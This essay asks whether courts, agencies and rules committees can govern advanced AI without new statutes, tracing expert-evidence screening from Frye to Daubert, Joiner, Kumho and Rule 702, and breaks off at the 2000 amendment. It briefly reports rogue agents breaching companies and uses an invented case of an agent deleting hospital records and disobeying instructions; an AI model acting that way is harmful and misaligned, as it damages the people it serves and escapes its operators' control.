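# Can Existing Institutions Govern Advanced AI Without New Legislation? The Evidence from How Courts Screen Science

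## The question and the institutions it concerns

AI governance means setting and enforcing rules for how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of the dispute is over who should make those rules. One camp holds that existing institutions, namely courts, regulators and the committees that write court rules, can manage using powers that predate AI-specific laws. The other camp wants AI statutes, which are laws that a legislature passes specifically to regulate AI systems or their developers.

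The dispute is sharpest over advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of work, from drafting contracts to writing programs. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, such as running a program, reading the result and choosing what to try next. By the end of 2026, agents can also break into computers. In early August, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, the White House settled a voluntary scheme for testing how well the strongest American models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The official line between advanced and ordinary models is secret. Under a June 2026 executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies), officials must build a classified test of hacking ability and decide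 what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

### One release, and who could act on it

In late June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. It is unclear whether the administration could have required this. Trump's June order offers developers a voluntary arrangement in which the government may examine a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Taft quotes a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

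Requests from a government can be hard to refuse, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In mid-October the administration had still not published the arrangement's text, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. It is also somewhat unclear who examines the models. Officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's center for AI safety, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

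Suppose the next developer refuses a request to test its model, disclose the test results or stop the release, and no AI statute applies. Congress or a state legislature could pass a law, if it had the time and the votes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices, could act against a developer that advertised safety claims it could not support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could step in if the company sold the model as part of a medical device. A judge could order a halt, but only in a lawsuit brought by someone with a legal claim and proof that harm was likely. A court rules committee could not stop the release, though it could affect what a jury heard if the matter came to trial. None of these regulators, judges or committees can require a test simply because the model is powerful.

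### How each institution makes law

A legislature makes law in advance and for everyone. In Congress, the House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. The resulting statute can impose new duties, set up an agency to enforce them and let private people sue. No other institution in the system has that range of powers, but statutes are hard to pass. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Days later Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that 11 had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. One of the 11 would impose transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit duties on developers of advanced AI.

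Courts make law as a by-product of settling disputes. A judge decides the case the parties bring and gives reasons, which lower courts in the same system follow in later cases. Lawyers call the accumulated result the common law. It can reach a new technology as soon as somebody sues over it, but how it develops depends on which lawsuits people happen to bring. Federal evidence law before 1975 was largely of this kind, a mix of common-law principles, state law and scattered statutes. In the history published by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, the scholar Edmund Morgan complains that it had grown "irregularly and in haphazard fashion", as judges added exception after exception to older rules.

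An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. Within those powers, it can write regulations, usually after publishing a draft for public comment, bring cases against individual companies, or publish guidance on how it reads the law. *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure* (Arnold and Musser, 2023) gives an example of how slowly an old power can be extended to a new subject. In 2002 the FTC claimed for the first time that a company's gross failure to protect customers' data could be an unfair or deceptive practice, under statutory words that date from 1938. It brought dozens of cases over the next decade but hesitated to write a formal regulation. No court explicitly agreed that data security fell within the agency's power until *FTC v. Wyndham* in 2015, when the court treated the FTC's earlier cases and informal statements as fair warning to companies. The FTC governed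 data security without a new statute, but it took thirteen years for a court to confirm that it could.

The fourth route is the least familiar, and the history of scientific evidence runs through it. In the Rules Enabling Act, Congress lets the Supreme Court prescribe rules of procedure and evidence for the federal courts. Committees do the real drafting. The U.S. Courts' *Overview for the Bench, Bar, and Public* lists seven stages:

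1. Anyone may send in a written suggestion. An advisory committee of judges, practicing lawyers, law professors and Justice Department representatives considers it and, if persuaded, drafts a change. Evidence has its own advisory committee.
2. With permission from the Standing Committee, which supervises all five advisory committees, the advisory committee publishes the draft. The public normally gets six months to comment, and there are hearings.
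3. The advisory committee reconsiders the draft in light of the comments.
4. The Standing Committee votes, normally in June.
5. The Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, normally votes in September.
6. The Supreme Court adopts the rule and sends it to Congress by May 1.
7. Congress has until December 1 to reject, change or delay it. If Congress does nothing, the rule becomes law.

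The whole process usually takes two to three years. A suggestion submitted in December 2026 would probably come up at the advisory committee's spring 2027 meeting, go out for comment that year, pass the Standing Committee and the Judicial Conference in 2028, and take effect on December 1, 2029. The committees can shorten this when the need is urgent.

Rulemaking is limited in scope as well as speed. Under the Act, whose text is in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Courts* (2023), a court rule may not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right". A rule that changes an evidentiary privilege (a right to keep something out of court, such as a conversation with one's lawyer) has no effect unless Congress approves it by statute. A committee could therefore change how a plaintiff proves that a model caused a loss, but it could not require the developer to test the model.

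### After harm and before release

Liability after harm is payment that a court orders once someone has been injured. The injured person must sue and show that the defendant broke a legal duty or sold a defective product, and that this caused the injury. Companies that expect to have to pay for injuries have a reason to be careful. Oversight before release consists of duties that a developer must meet whether or not anyone is ever harmed, such as running tests, filing reports, or waiting for permission.

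Existing law already supplies some of the second kind. Arnold and Musser point out that in 2023 the FDA used its existing authority over medical devices to set detailed testing and labeling conditions for software that spots lesions during endoscopy. But that authority covers a particular use, and the same general-purpose model may both read scans and write marketing copy.

Liability can exist in law and achieve little if the rules about who may testify, and about what, make the right to sue nearly worthless. Victims of stagecoach crashes could in theory sue the driver, but Arnold and Musser write that until the middle of the nineteenth century, evidence law barred testimony from anyone with an interest in the outcome, including the victim. Injured factory workers also had a right to sue, but using it was so costly that state governments eventually replaced it with administrative compensation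 schemes.

### Admissibility and weight

Those rules depend on a distinction between two questions that people outside the law tend to treat as one. In an invented case, a hospital sues a developer because an agent deleted patient records. The hospital calls an expert who built her own test and found that the model disobeys instructions in one session out of fifty.

The judge decides whether the jury may hear the hospital's expert, which is a question of admissibility. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony, meaning opinion evidence from a witness with specialized knowledge. If the developer objects, the hospital must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, her methods are reliable and she has applied them reliably to the facts. Lawyers call this duty of the judge gatekeeping. If she is allowed to testify, the jury decides how much weight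 to give her testimony after the developer's lawyers have cross-examined her and called their own expert.

If the judge excludes the hospital's expert and the hospital has no other proof that the model caused the loss, the judge can rule for the developer without a trial. But a judge need not make any finding under Rule 702 about an expert's testimony when neither side objects to it, as the National Academies note in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on science that federal judges use.

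### Adapt old law, or write new law

People who would adapt old law point out that most AI harms are familiar. Swindlers used letters and telephones before they used chatbots, and fraud law did not need new rules for each. They also argue that a judge applying a general rule to facts proved in court knows more than a legislator guessing about future models. Early statutes can freeze a technology as it stood, and companies rich enough to lobby can shape them. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues on these grounds that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

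Those who want new law point to a developer about to release a dangerous model. No one has been hurt yet, so no one has grounds to sue. The model is not a medical device or any other regulated product. Only the developer has the test results that would show the danger, and if the model can break into thousands of companies, damages paid years later may cover only a small fraction of the loss. In their view, only a legislature can order the developer to test, disclose and wait. Arnold and Musser think existing law covers far more of AI than most people suppose, but they still conclude that it will not be enough on its own. Their reasons are mostly procedural and concern who may sue, whether enforcers have to wait for harm, and who carries the burden of proof. Changing those rules is primarily up to Congress and the state legislatures, though agencies and courts have some room to change them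 too.

Much of this depends on facts that can be investigated. These include how well and how quickly an old institution staffed by generalists can learn to judge technical claims, and whether it can do so in time to prevent the damage.

### Why the courtroom history is a useful test

For a century, American judges, few of them scientists, have had to decide which technical claims a jury may hear, on subjects they could not check for themselves. Under *Frye*, a 1923 decision about a lie detector, they deferred to whatever the relevant field generally accepted. Since *Daubert*, in 1993, federal judges have had to assess reliability themselves, which Chief Justice Rehnquist feared would turn them into "amateur scientists". An official who reads a developer's safety tests today is in much the same position as a judge who had to rule on a toxicologist's animal studies. Researchers have measured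 the effects of *Daubert*, which nobody can yet do for AI oversight.

The parallel covers only part of the problem, because judges controlled what a jury heard about a drug or a fingerprint but did not decide whether the drug went on sale.

The courts also depended on a legislature. The Supreme Court approved a set of evidence rules in November 1972, over a dissent from Justice William O. Douglas, who denied that the Court had authority to write them. The rules reached Congress in February 1973 and were due to take effect that July. In March, Congress passed a law, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code, under which they would have no force until Congress expressly approved them. The Court's version had taken 13 years of work, according to the White House file on the eventual bill, now in the Ford Library. Congress spent almost two more years on hearings and revisions. Among other changes,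 it removed all nine specific privileges the drafters had proposed, according to the Federal Judicial Center. President Ford signed the result on January 2, 1975. Congress has intervened since, for instance in 1994, when it rewrote a proposed amendment to Rule 412, on evidence about the sexual history of victims.

Rule 702 was part of the 1975 statute. The National Academies explain that the justices gave up general acceptance as the sole test in *Daubert* partly because they found nothing in the text Congress had enacted that required it.

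## How the general acceptance test worked, 1923 to 1993

The general acceptance test comes from one sentence in a court opinion, not from legislation. The opinion is *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on a murder conviction. According to Lepore's *On Evidence* (2015), it is 669 words long and cites no precedents or scientific works.

### The murder case

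In November 1920 a gunman killed Dr. R. W. Brown, a physician and insurance executive, at his home in Washington. In August 1921 James Alphonso Frye, whom the police were holding over a robbery, confessed. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, he said he had fired in self-defense after a quarrel over the price of a prescription. He later retracted the confession, saying that a detective had offered to drop the robbery charge and share the $1,000 reward, and that he had expected an alibi to defeat the murder charge. The alibi failed at trial because one witness could offer only a deathbed statement and another never testified.

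Frye's two young lawyers were taking an evening course in legal psychology from William Moulton Marston, a Harvard-trained lawyer and psychologist who believed he could detect lies by measuring blood pressure. Lepore thinks the lawyers meant the trial as a test case for Marston's method. In June 1922 Marston questioned Frye in jail while measuring his blood pressure, and concluded that the confession was false.

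The theory, as the D.C. Circuit summarized it, was that lying takes effort, unlike telling the truth, and brings a fear of detection. A liar's systolic blood pressure (the peak with each heartbeat) should therefore rise as the questions approach what he is hiding. An honest but nervous person's pressure should be highest at the start and then gradually fall.

The trial judge, Walter McCoy, refused to let the jury hear Marston or watch a new test. "We do not bring experimental matters into court," he said, and he thought jurors could judge for themselves whether a man was lying. He admitted spending less than five minutes on Marston's papers, and said his own opinion of them was "not worth the breath that utters it". The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, and McCoy sentenced him to life.

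On appeal, Frye's lawyers relied on an older rule that let skilled witnesses testify on any question that ordinary people lacked the experience to judge. The D.C. Circuit wrote that a scientific discovery passes through a "twilight zone" between the experimental and the demonstrable, and it added the condition that whatever an expert reasons from must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The court found that Marston's test did not yet have that acceptance among "physiological and psychological authorities", so it upheld the conviction.

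The judges did not explain how they knew what those authorities thought. Four years later the legal scholar C. T. McCormick asked 88 members of the American Psychological Association whether deception tests were accurate enough for judges and jurors to consider. Lepore reports that 18 said yes, 13 said no and 7 were doubtful. A profession this divided would probably still have failed the test, but it had hardly rejected the idea. Lepore suspects that the judges also said so little because federal agents had arrested Marston for fraud in March 1923, while the appeal was pending. Prosecutors dropped the charges only in January 1924, after the ruling. The opinion mentions neither Marston nor his arrest, so this remains a guess.

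### Applying the test

Later courts turned the sentence into a procedure. The judge began with the method: what was it, and was it new? Established methods needed no screening. California's courts, for example, looked for "repeated use, study, testing and confirmation by scientists or trained technicians", according to Polizzi (2017), in *How Long Do We Keep Fryeing?*

Next the judge decided which field the method belonged to. The side offering the evidence then had to use expert witnesses, published articles or earlier rulings to show that people in that field generally accepted the method. Acceptance did not have to be unanimous. California's highest court eventually defined it as agreement among a representative range of the field's qualified scientists. If the method passed, the judge still had to check that the witness was qualified and, in California, had followed correct procedures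 in the case.

Scientists, not the judge, decided whether the method worked. In *United States v. Addison* (1974), the D.C. Circuit defended this on the ground that the people best qualified to assess a method would have "the determinative voice". *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon 2018) calls the arrangement "delegatory gatekeeping". It suited judges, who, as the law professor Daniel Faigman observes, are drawn from people who found out early that science was not for them. A judge who could not evaluate a paper on blood pressure could still ask several physiologists what their colleagues thought of it. In *People v. King* (1968), the California Court of Appeal called general acceptance "primarily a question of fact", which is the kind of question trial judges settle every day.

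But the judge still had to decide who counted as the field and what exactly its members had to accept. Courts learned how much those choices mattered when prosecutors began offering voiceprints as evidence.

### One method, two fields

A spectrograph turns a recording of speech into a graph, with time along the bottom, frequency up the side and thicker lines for louder sound. The examiner picks out short words, such as "the" and "me", that both a known and an unknown speaker have said. He compares the graphs by eye and the recordings by ear, then gives a largely subjective opinion on whether the two speakers are the same person.

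The best-known voiceprint examiner was Lieutenant Ernest Nash of the Michigan State Police. His testimony was central to *People v. Kelly* (1976), an extortion case that reached the Supreme Court of California. Nash, the only expert to testify, had matched the defendant's voice to threatening telephone calls. He told the trial judge that people who were familiar with voiceprint analysis, and used it, considered it reliable. The method easily passes the general acceptance test if the relevant field consists only of those people. The judge admitted the evidence and convicted Kelly.

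In *Addison*, the D.C. Circuit defined the field more broadly and asked what the scientific community as a whole thought of voiceprint identification. An anonymous caller had lured a police sergeant into an ambush, and Nash had identified one of the defendants as the caller. Donald Stuart, who directed a phonetics laboratory at Georgetown University, called it "dangerous and irresponsible" to claim absolute identifications from spectrograms. Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had softened his vocal opposition after the speech scientist Oscar Tosi published an experiment on voice identification, but he said that nobody yet knew the error rate in the general population. With scientists like these included in the field, the technique was not generally accepted, and the court ruled that the jury should not have heard the voiceprint evidence. It upheld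 the convictions because the sergeant had recognized his attackers.

The same reversal happened within a single California bribery prosecution. In 1973 an appeals court allowed voiceprints at a preliminary hearing, relying on Nash and Tosi and on the opinions of experts "familiar with its use". At trial, the defendant's lawyers called Ladefoged, and the judge excluded the voiceprints.

In *Kelly*, the Supreme Court of California sided with the wider field and reversed the conviction. Nash, who vouched for the technique, was one of its leading proponents and had about 50 hours of college credit in relevant subjects but no degree. Polizzi interprets the ruling as favoring scientists over technicians and police officers, and as a warning against relying on one witness, especially one too close to the method to judge it fairly.

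Many members of a widely defined field may never have heard of the method, as Polizzi notes, while a narrowly defined field can shrink to a few enthusiasts. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, conceded in 1978 that the choice of field "appears to influence the result".

Even once the relevant field was settled, its members might accept part of a method and doubt the rest. A phonetician could believe that Tosi's examiners had done well on his sample of speakers and still doubt, as Ladefoged did, that they would do well on women's voices, mimics, or the public at large. In 1974 a California appeals court excluded voiceprints in a case about a disguised voice, citing the lack of acceptance for disguised and mimicked voices in particular. In *Addison*, the D.C. Circuit held that the trial judge had wrongly concentrated on whether Nash's own conclusion was reliable.

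The 1923 Frye opinion required acceptance of "the thing from which the deduction is made" but did not make clear what that thing was. In Frye's own case, it could have been either the idea that emotion raises blood pressure or the much bolder idea that an examiner can detect a lie from the blood pressure curve.

Courts using the same test therefore reached opposite results on voiceprints. In 1975, the highest court in Massachusetts acknowledged that some scientists had serious reservations about voiceprints but held that they met the *Frye* test. According to an archived Department of Justice manual entry, *Admissibility Of Spectrograms (Voice Prints)*, most courts that considered the question admitted the evidence.

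### Why courts adopted it

Courts outside Washington adopted the rule slowly. *Frye, Frye, Again* (Bernstein 2001) reports that for decades they used it almost exclusively in criminal cases, and lie detectors were the standard example. In *United States v. DeBetham* (S.D. Cal. 1972), prosecutors argued that every federal precedent since *Frye* had gone against such tests. In 1974, the D.C. Circuit gave two examples of other federal appeals courts that had adopted its standard, and the older dated from 1958, thirty-five years after *Frye*.

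New forensic techniques then gave judges a reason to look for a rule, and in the 1970s *Frye* became a national standard. The Kansas Supreme Court later wrote that practically every American court to consider new scientific evidence had accepted the rule. A survey that Lepore cites found more than 600 federal citations of *Frye* between 1932 and 1988, making it one of only two pre-1932 decisions among the most cited appeals court cases. This incremental adaptation, in which judges extended an old rule to new technology case by case, needed no statute but took about half a century.

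*Kelly* contains the fullest defense of the test among these rulings. The California judges favored the test chiefly because it was conservative. They thought that jurors give too much weight to experts with impressive credentials, and that a new technique has a "misleading aura of certainty". Polizzi cites a 2010 telephone survey of 1,201 potential jurors in California that supports this worry. On a scale from 1 (extremely reliable) to 4 (not at all reliable), they rated scientific evidence 1.18 on average, and testimony from police, victims and eyewitnesses 3.07. But the survey measured general attitudes, and jurors who have sat through a cross-examination may be harder to impress.

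The judges also hoped the test would produce consistent rulings, since individual judges might disagree about a technique even when scientists agreed. The conflicting voiceprint rulings are poor evidence that it did, though the conflict gave the court another reason for caution. Once an appeals court approves a technique in a published decision, that decision can control later trials until someone shows that scientific opinion has changed, so an early mistake could affect many defendants.

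To my mind the D.C. Circuit's practical argument in *Addison* is stronger.

A general acceptance requirement guarantees that several experts understand the technique, so the other side can find someone to check the work. A defendant can't do that if the only person in the country who can read a voiceprint is testifying for the prosecution.

### The case against it

The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that its test "retards somewhat" the use of new methods, because scientists need time to study a technique before they can agree on it. This delays sound methods as well as unsound ones. The hospital's expert in the earlier example, who built her own test of an AI agent, would have failed the general acceptance test however careful she had been, because nobody else had used her method. AI changes every few months, so a method for testing it might be obsolete by the time the field accepted it.

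Friedman (1994), in *The Death and Transfiguration of Frye*, objects that the standard does not fit the rest of evidence law. Trials exist to deal with conflicting evidence, and a judge ordinarily admits whatever could reasonably help the jury. General acceptance seems to him closer to the standard for judicial notice, in which a judge accepts a fact as beyond dispute without proof. He adds that the majority in a field can be wrong, and that its views may reflect the interests of whoever could afford to pay for the research. On many questions that reach court, too few people have done research for a majority view to exist.

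The test also allowed practitioners to vouch for themselves, as Nash did. Polizzi notes that some communities may accept a technique because it serves their purposes, whether or not it is valid. In *We've Been Here Before*, a history written with AI policy in mind, Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that "self-policing by technical experts is never enough" to earn public trust. A judge who asked whether the field accepts a developer's safety test would face the same problem as with voiceprints, and would have to decide whether the field means only the developers' own testers or also outside scientists with no stake in the product.

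### The silence of 1975

Congress did not settle the test's future when it enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence. The original Rule 702 let a qualified expert testify if "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge" would assist the jury, and none of the rules mentioned *Frye*.

Lawyers could read that silence as keeping the test or as dropping it. The D.C. Circuit had looked at the draft rules in 1974 and seen a trend toward admitting more evidence, but it inferred from the drafters' commentary on a neighboring rule that judges would keep the power to exclude whole categories of expert testimony. Friedman reads the text as leaving no room for a general acceptance requirement, because it admits whatever helps the jury. Several federal circuits went on applying *Frye* and others did not, so one federal court could admit an expert whom another would exclude. State courts, which the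 federal rules do not bind, made their own choices. California reaffirmed the test in *Kelly* less than a year after the federal rules took effect.

By the early 1990s, Bernstein writes, *Frye* had become the focus of a fight over scientific evidence in toxic-injury suits, in which people blame a drug or a chemical for their illness. One of these suits, over the anti-nausea drug Bendectin, reached the Supreme Court as *Daubert*. In 1993 the justices ended the eighteen-year disagreement by holding that the 1975 rules had displaced *Frye* in federal courts.

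## How Daubert and Rule 702 made judges assess reliability

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin during pregnancy, and the two families sued its maker, Merrell Dow, in a California state court. The company moved the cases to federal court and asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the families had no admissible evidence that Bendectin causes birth defects in humans.

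Merrell Dow relied on Steven Lamm, a physician and epidemiologist (someone who studies patterns of disease in human populations). Lamm had read more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin causes malformations. The families answered with eight experts, who also had impressive credentials. These experts pointed to malformations in laboratory animals, test-tube studies, and chemical similarities between the drug and substances known to cause birth defects. They also presented recalculations of the published human data that they said showed a link.

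The trial judge ruled against the families. He held that animal and chemical studies could not prove causation when so much human data was available, and he excluded the recalculations because nobody had published or peer-reviewed them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited *Frye* and agreed. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside that judgment and sent the case back.

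### Two words in a statute

All nine justices agreed that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye*. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, interpreted the rules "as we would any statute". Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible unless some other law keeps it out, and he found none that required general acceptance. He added that a rigid requirement of that kind would conflict with the rules' "liberal thrust".

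On its own, this would have let almost any qualified expert testify. Seven justices found a limit in the words "scientific" and "knowledge" in Rule 702. Blackmun reasoned that "scientific" implies the methods of science and that "knowledge" means more than belief or speculation. The judge must therefore make sure that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant.

Relevance includes what Blackmun called "fit", meaning that the testimony must help the jury decide a question in dispute. An astronomer's testimony that the moon was full helps a jury decide how dark the night was, but not whether somebody behaved irrationally that night, unless there is sound evidence that full moons have that effect. Blackmun added in a footnote that the side offering the expert must show by a preponderance of proof, meaning more likely than not, that the requirements for admission are met. Many judges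 overlooked the footnote, and the rule-makers were still dealing with the consequences thirty years later.

### What a judge should look at

Blackmun offered five considerations, now known as the *Daubert* factors:

- Testing. Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so? He called this ordinarily a key question.
- Peer review and publication. Other scientists may catch mistakes, but Blackmun noted that some sound ideas are too new or too specialized for a journal.
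- The known or potential error rate. His example was a case that surveyed studies of voiceprint errors.
- Standards that control how people carry out the technique.
- General acceptance, which survived as one consideration among several. A well-known technique with few supporters deserves skepticism.

He called the inquiry "flexible" and declined to offer a "definitive checklist". Judges were to examine an expert's method, not the conclusions. Unlike the *Frye* test, the new one also covered established techniques, so a lawyer could challenge a method that courts had admitted for decades. The hospital's expert in the invented case, who built her own test of an AI agent, would now at least get a hearing on whether her test worked.

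### Rehnquist's objection

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that *Frye* no longer applied and would have stopped there. He noted that large parts of the 22 briefs filed by outsiders discussed scientific method and peer review, subjects far from a judge's expertise. He wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability" (whether some observation could prove it wrong), and he suspected that some trial judges would be too. He accepted that Rule 702 gave judges some gatekeeping role, but he did not think it gave them "the obligation or the authority to become amateur scientists." He also complained that the majority had not applied its observations to any actual testimony, and he asked whether they covered technical experts.

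Blackmun, writing for the majority, replied, "We are confident that federal judges possess the capacity to undertake this review," but cited no evidence for that confidence. He pointed out that Rehnquist accepted a gatekeeping duty without explaining what it entailed, and thought it better to describe the duty than to leave judges guessing.

Blackmun also relied on juries, cross-examination and the judge's power to end a case if the admitted evidence was too weak to support a reasonable jury's verdict. Merrell Dow had warned of a "free-for-all" of pseudoscience, but he thought the company underrated juries and cross-examination. Supporters of the families feared that judges would enforce scientific orthodoxy. Blackmun conceded that gatekeeping would sometimes keep real discoveries from a jury, but he wrote that the law must settle disputes "finally and quickly", even though scientists can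 always revise their conclusions.

The families lost anyway when the Ninth Circuit applied the new test in 1995 and excluded their experts again. According to the National Academies, the judges gave weight to whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit, and these experts had not. Nobody had peer-reviewed their work, and they had not explained their methods. The court had "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

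### Joiner and the gap between data and conclusion

Robert Joiner, an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, often had to put his hands into transformer fluid, some of which turned out to contain PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978. He developed lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years and had a family history of the disease, but his experts were prepared to testify that PCBs had helped cause it. The trial judge excluded their testimony and ended the case. An appeals court reversed, saying it would review the exclusion of expert testimony with particular strictness because the rules favored admission.

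In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach. Appeals judges must defer to a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert's testimony, and can reverse it only for an "abuse of discretion", which roughly means a decision outside the range a reasonable judge could reach.

The justices then upheld the exclusion. Joiner's experts had cited a study in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected huge doses of PCBs into their stomachs or abdomens. Joiner was an adult, his exposure was far smaller, and he had a different cancer. Of four human studies, one did not mention PCBs, and another followed people who had also eaten toxic rice oil. In the other two, the researchers had found more lung cancer deaths than expected among exposed workers but had not attributed the deaths to PCBs. Rehnquist, now writing for the Court, said that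 a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion". This blurred Blackmun's line between method and conclusion, because a judge can't tell whether the gap is too wide without considering the expert's conclusion.

Stevens objected to this part of the ruling. Joiner's experts had never claimed that any one study proved their point. They had weighed all the evidence together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses cancer risks, while the trial judge had rejected the studies one at a time. Stevens also noted that only one of the studies was in the record, which is a poor basis for judging how well the experts had weighed the research. Some courts have since taken a similar view. According to the National Academies, the First Circuit in 2011 reversed a judge who had considered the parts of an argument based on combined evidence in isolation.

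Under deferential review, whether a court admits a scientific claim may depend on which judge hears it, a drawback that *Frye*'s defenders would have recognized. The Court did not hold that admitting Joiner's experts would have been wrong. Another judge could have admitted the same experts on the same studies and been upheld too.

### Kumho Tire and everyone else

In July 1993 a tire blew out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan, killing one passenger and severely injuring others. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, blamed a defect. Carlson looked for four physical signs that a driver had overloaded or underinflated a tire. If he found fewer than two, and no other likely cause, he concluded that the tire was defective. The Carmichaels' tire was about five years old and bald in places, with two badly repaired punctures. He conceded that it showed all four signs to some degree, but judged none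 of them significant.

The trial judge excluded Carlson's testimony. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that *Daubert* covered only science and Carlson relied on experience. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court answered the question Rehnquist had raised six years earlier. It held that the gatekeeping duty covers every expert, because Rule 702 lists "technical" and "other specialized" knowledge along with scientific knowledge and no clear line divides them. Judges may use other measures where the *Daubert* factors don't make sense.

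Under the common standard, an expert must bring to court the "same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field use in their ordinary work. Nobody suggested that Carlson, had he still been working for the tire maker Michelin, would have reported a defect on the grounds he gave in court. The ruling matters for AI because many people who probe models for weaknesses rely more on skill and experience than on published theory, and judges have to screen their testimony too.

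### From motion to ruling

Lawyers usually challenge an opposing expert before trial, after reading the expert's report and questioning the expert under oath. They file a motion asking the judge to exclude the testimony. In civil cases, defendants often combine it with a motion for summary judgment, which is judgment without a trial. They argue that the testimony should be excluded and that the plaintiff can't prove an essential point without it.

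The judge may rule on the papers or hold a *Daubert* hearing, at which the experts testify without a jury, as long as both sides have a fair chance to be heard. The ordinary rules of evidence, apart from privileges, do not bind the judge at this stage, so she can consider material that a jury would never see. She may have to decide whether an expert examined the data he says he examined. But in *Elcock v. Kmart* (2000) an appeals court held that a judge should not have counted an expert's fraud against him when it was unrelated to his professional work. Lawyers can raise such misconduct in front of the jury.

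Judges must assess reliability even when they doubt their own grasp of the science. The National Academies describe a case against the supplement maker Metabolife in which the trial judge held a thorough hearing on two experts, said he did not "pretend to know enough" to justify excluding them, and let both testify to the jury. He was more or less the judge Rehnquist had predicted, one unsure of the science, but the appeals court ruled in 2005 that he had abandoned his duty.

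An overconfident judge can make the opposite mistake. After a fire destroyed a cabin, an investigator concluded that a pilot light had ignited vapors from freshly applied deck stain. Both sides accepted his qualifications and his method. The judge still excluded his opinion as speculative, citing eyewitnesses who contradicted it. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit reversed, because weighing an expert's account against other evidence is the jury's job.

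The ruling should come with reasons on the record, so that an appeals court can check whether the judge asked the right questions.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer in the invented hospital case says that an employee, not its agent, deleted the patient records. The hospital hires an engineer whose method uses server logs to tell whether an agent or a person made a deletion. She has tested it on 200 past deletions whose cause she knew, and it got 6 wrong.

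Testing counts in her favor because she checked a claim that could have failed. The judge should still ask how she checked it. If she knew the answers while reading the logs, or adjusted the method until it fitted those same 200 cases, her score shows little about how well it would work on a new case. If the 200 deletions came from a different kind of agent, the test may not apply to this agent. No rule sets how similar the tested cases must be to the current one, so the judge has to decide.

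Her error rate is 6 out of 200, or 3 percent, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be between about 1 and 6 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The direction of the errors may matter more. Suppose people made 100 of the test deletions and agents made the other 100, and in all six errors she attributed a person's deletion to an agent. Her error rate for deletions made by people would then be 6 percent.

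In a hospital where agents made only 50 of 1,000 deletions, the method would catch all 50 but would also blame agents for 57 of the 950 deletions that people made. When it blamed an agent, it would be wrong more often than right. If agents had made 500 of the deletions, about 94 percent of the deletions it blamed on agents would be theirs. The engineer's test is the same in both situations, and the judge can't determine from the *Daubert* factors which one she is dealing with. Rule 702 also sets no maximum error rate.

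On publication, the engineer's paper is still under review, which counts against her a little, though the method is new. On standards, the judge would want a written procedure that another engineer could follow to the same result. If she just looks at the log and forms an impression, she has a problem close to Carlson's. Acceptance depends on how broadly one describes the method. Investigators read server logs every day, but nobody else uses her way of telling agents from people. This raises the old *Frye* question of what exactly the field has to accept, though the answer no longer decides admissibility by itself.

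The test has no rule for weighing these factors against each other. One careful judge could admit the engineer, expecting the developer's lawyers to show the jury the arithmetic about the 950 deletions, while another could exclude her because her method lacks standards and outside checking. Either ruling might well survive an appeal.

Appeals courts' deference to trial judges has limits. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a trial judge excluded results from STRmix, a program that estimates whether a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. The Sixth Circuit applied the *Daubert* factors and reversed. Laboratories had tested the program on mixtures they had made, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it, and it correctly ruled out 99.1 percent of people who had not contributed. Published standards covered such software, and the FBI used STRmix. Few methods for testing AI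 models have a comparable record.

### Rewriting the rule, twice

In 2000, an amendment added the standards from the three Supreme Court decisions to the text of Rule 702. It required experts to have "sufficient facts or data", use "reliable principles and methods", and apply those methods reliably to the case. The committee's note repeated that the side offering the expert must prove each point by a preponderance of the evidence.

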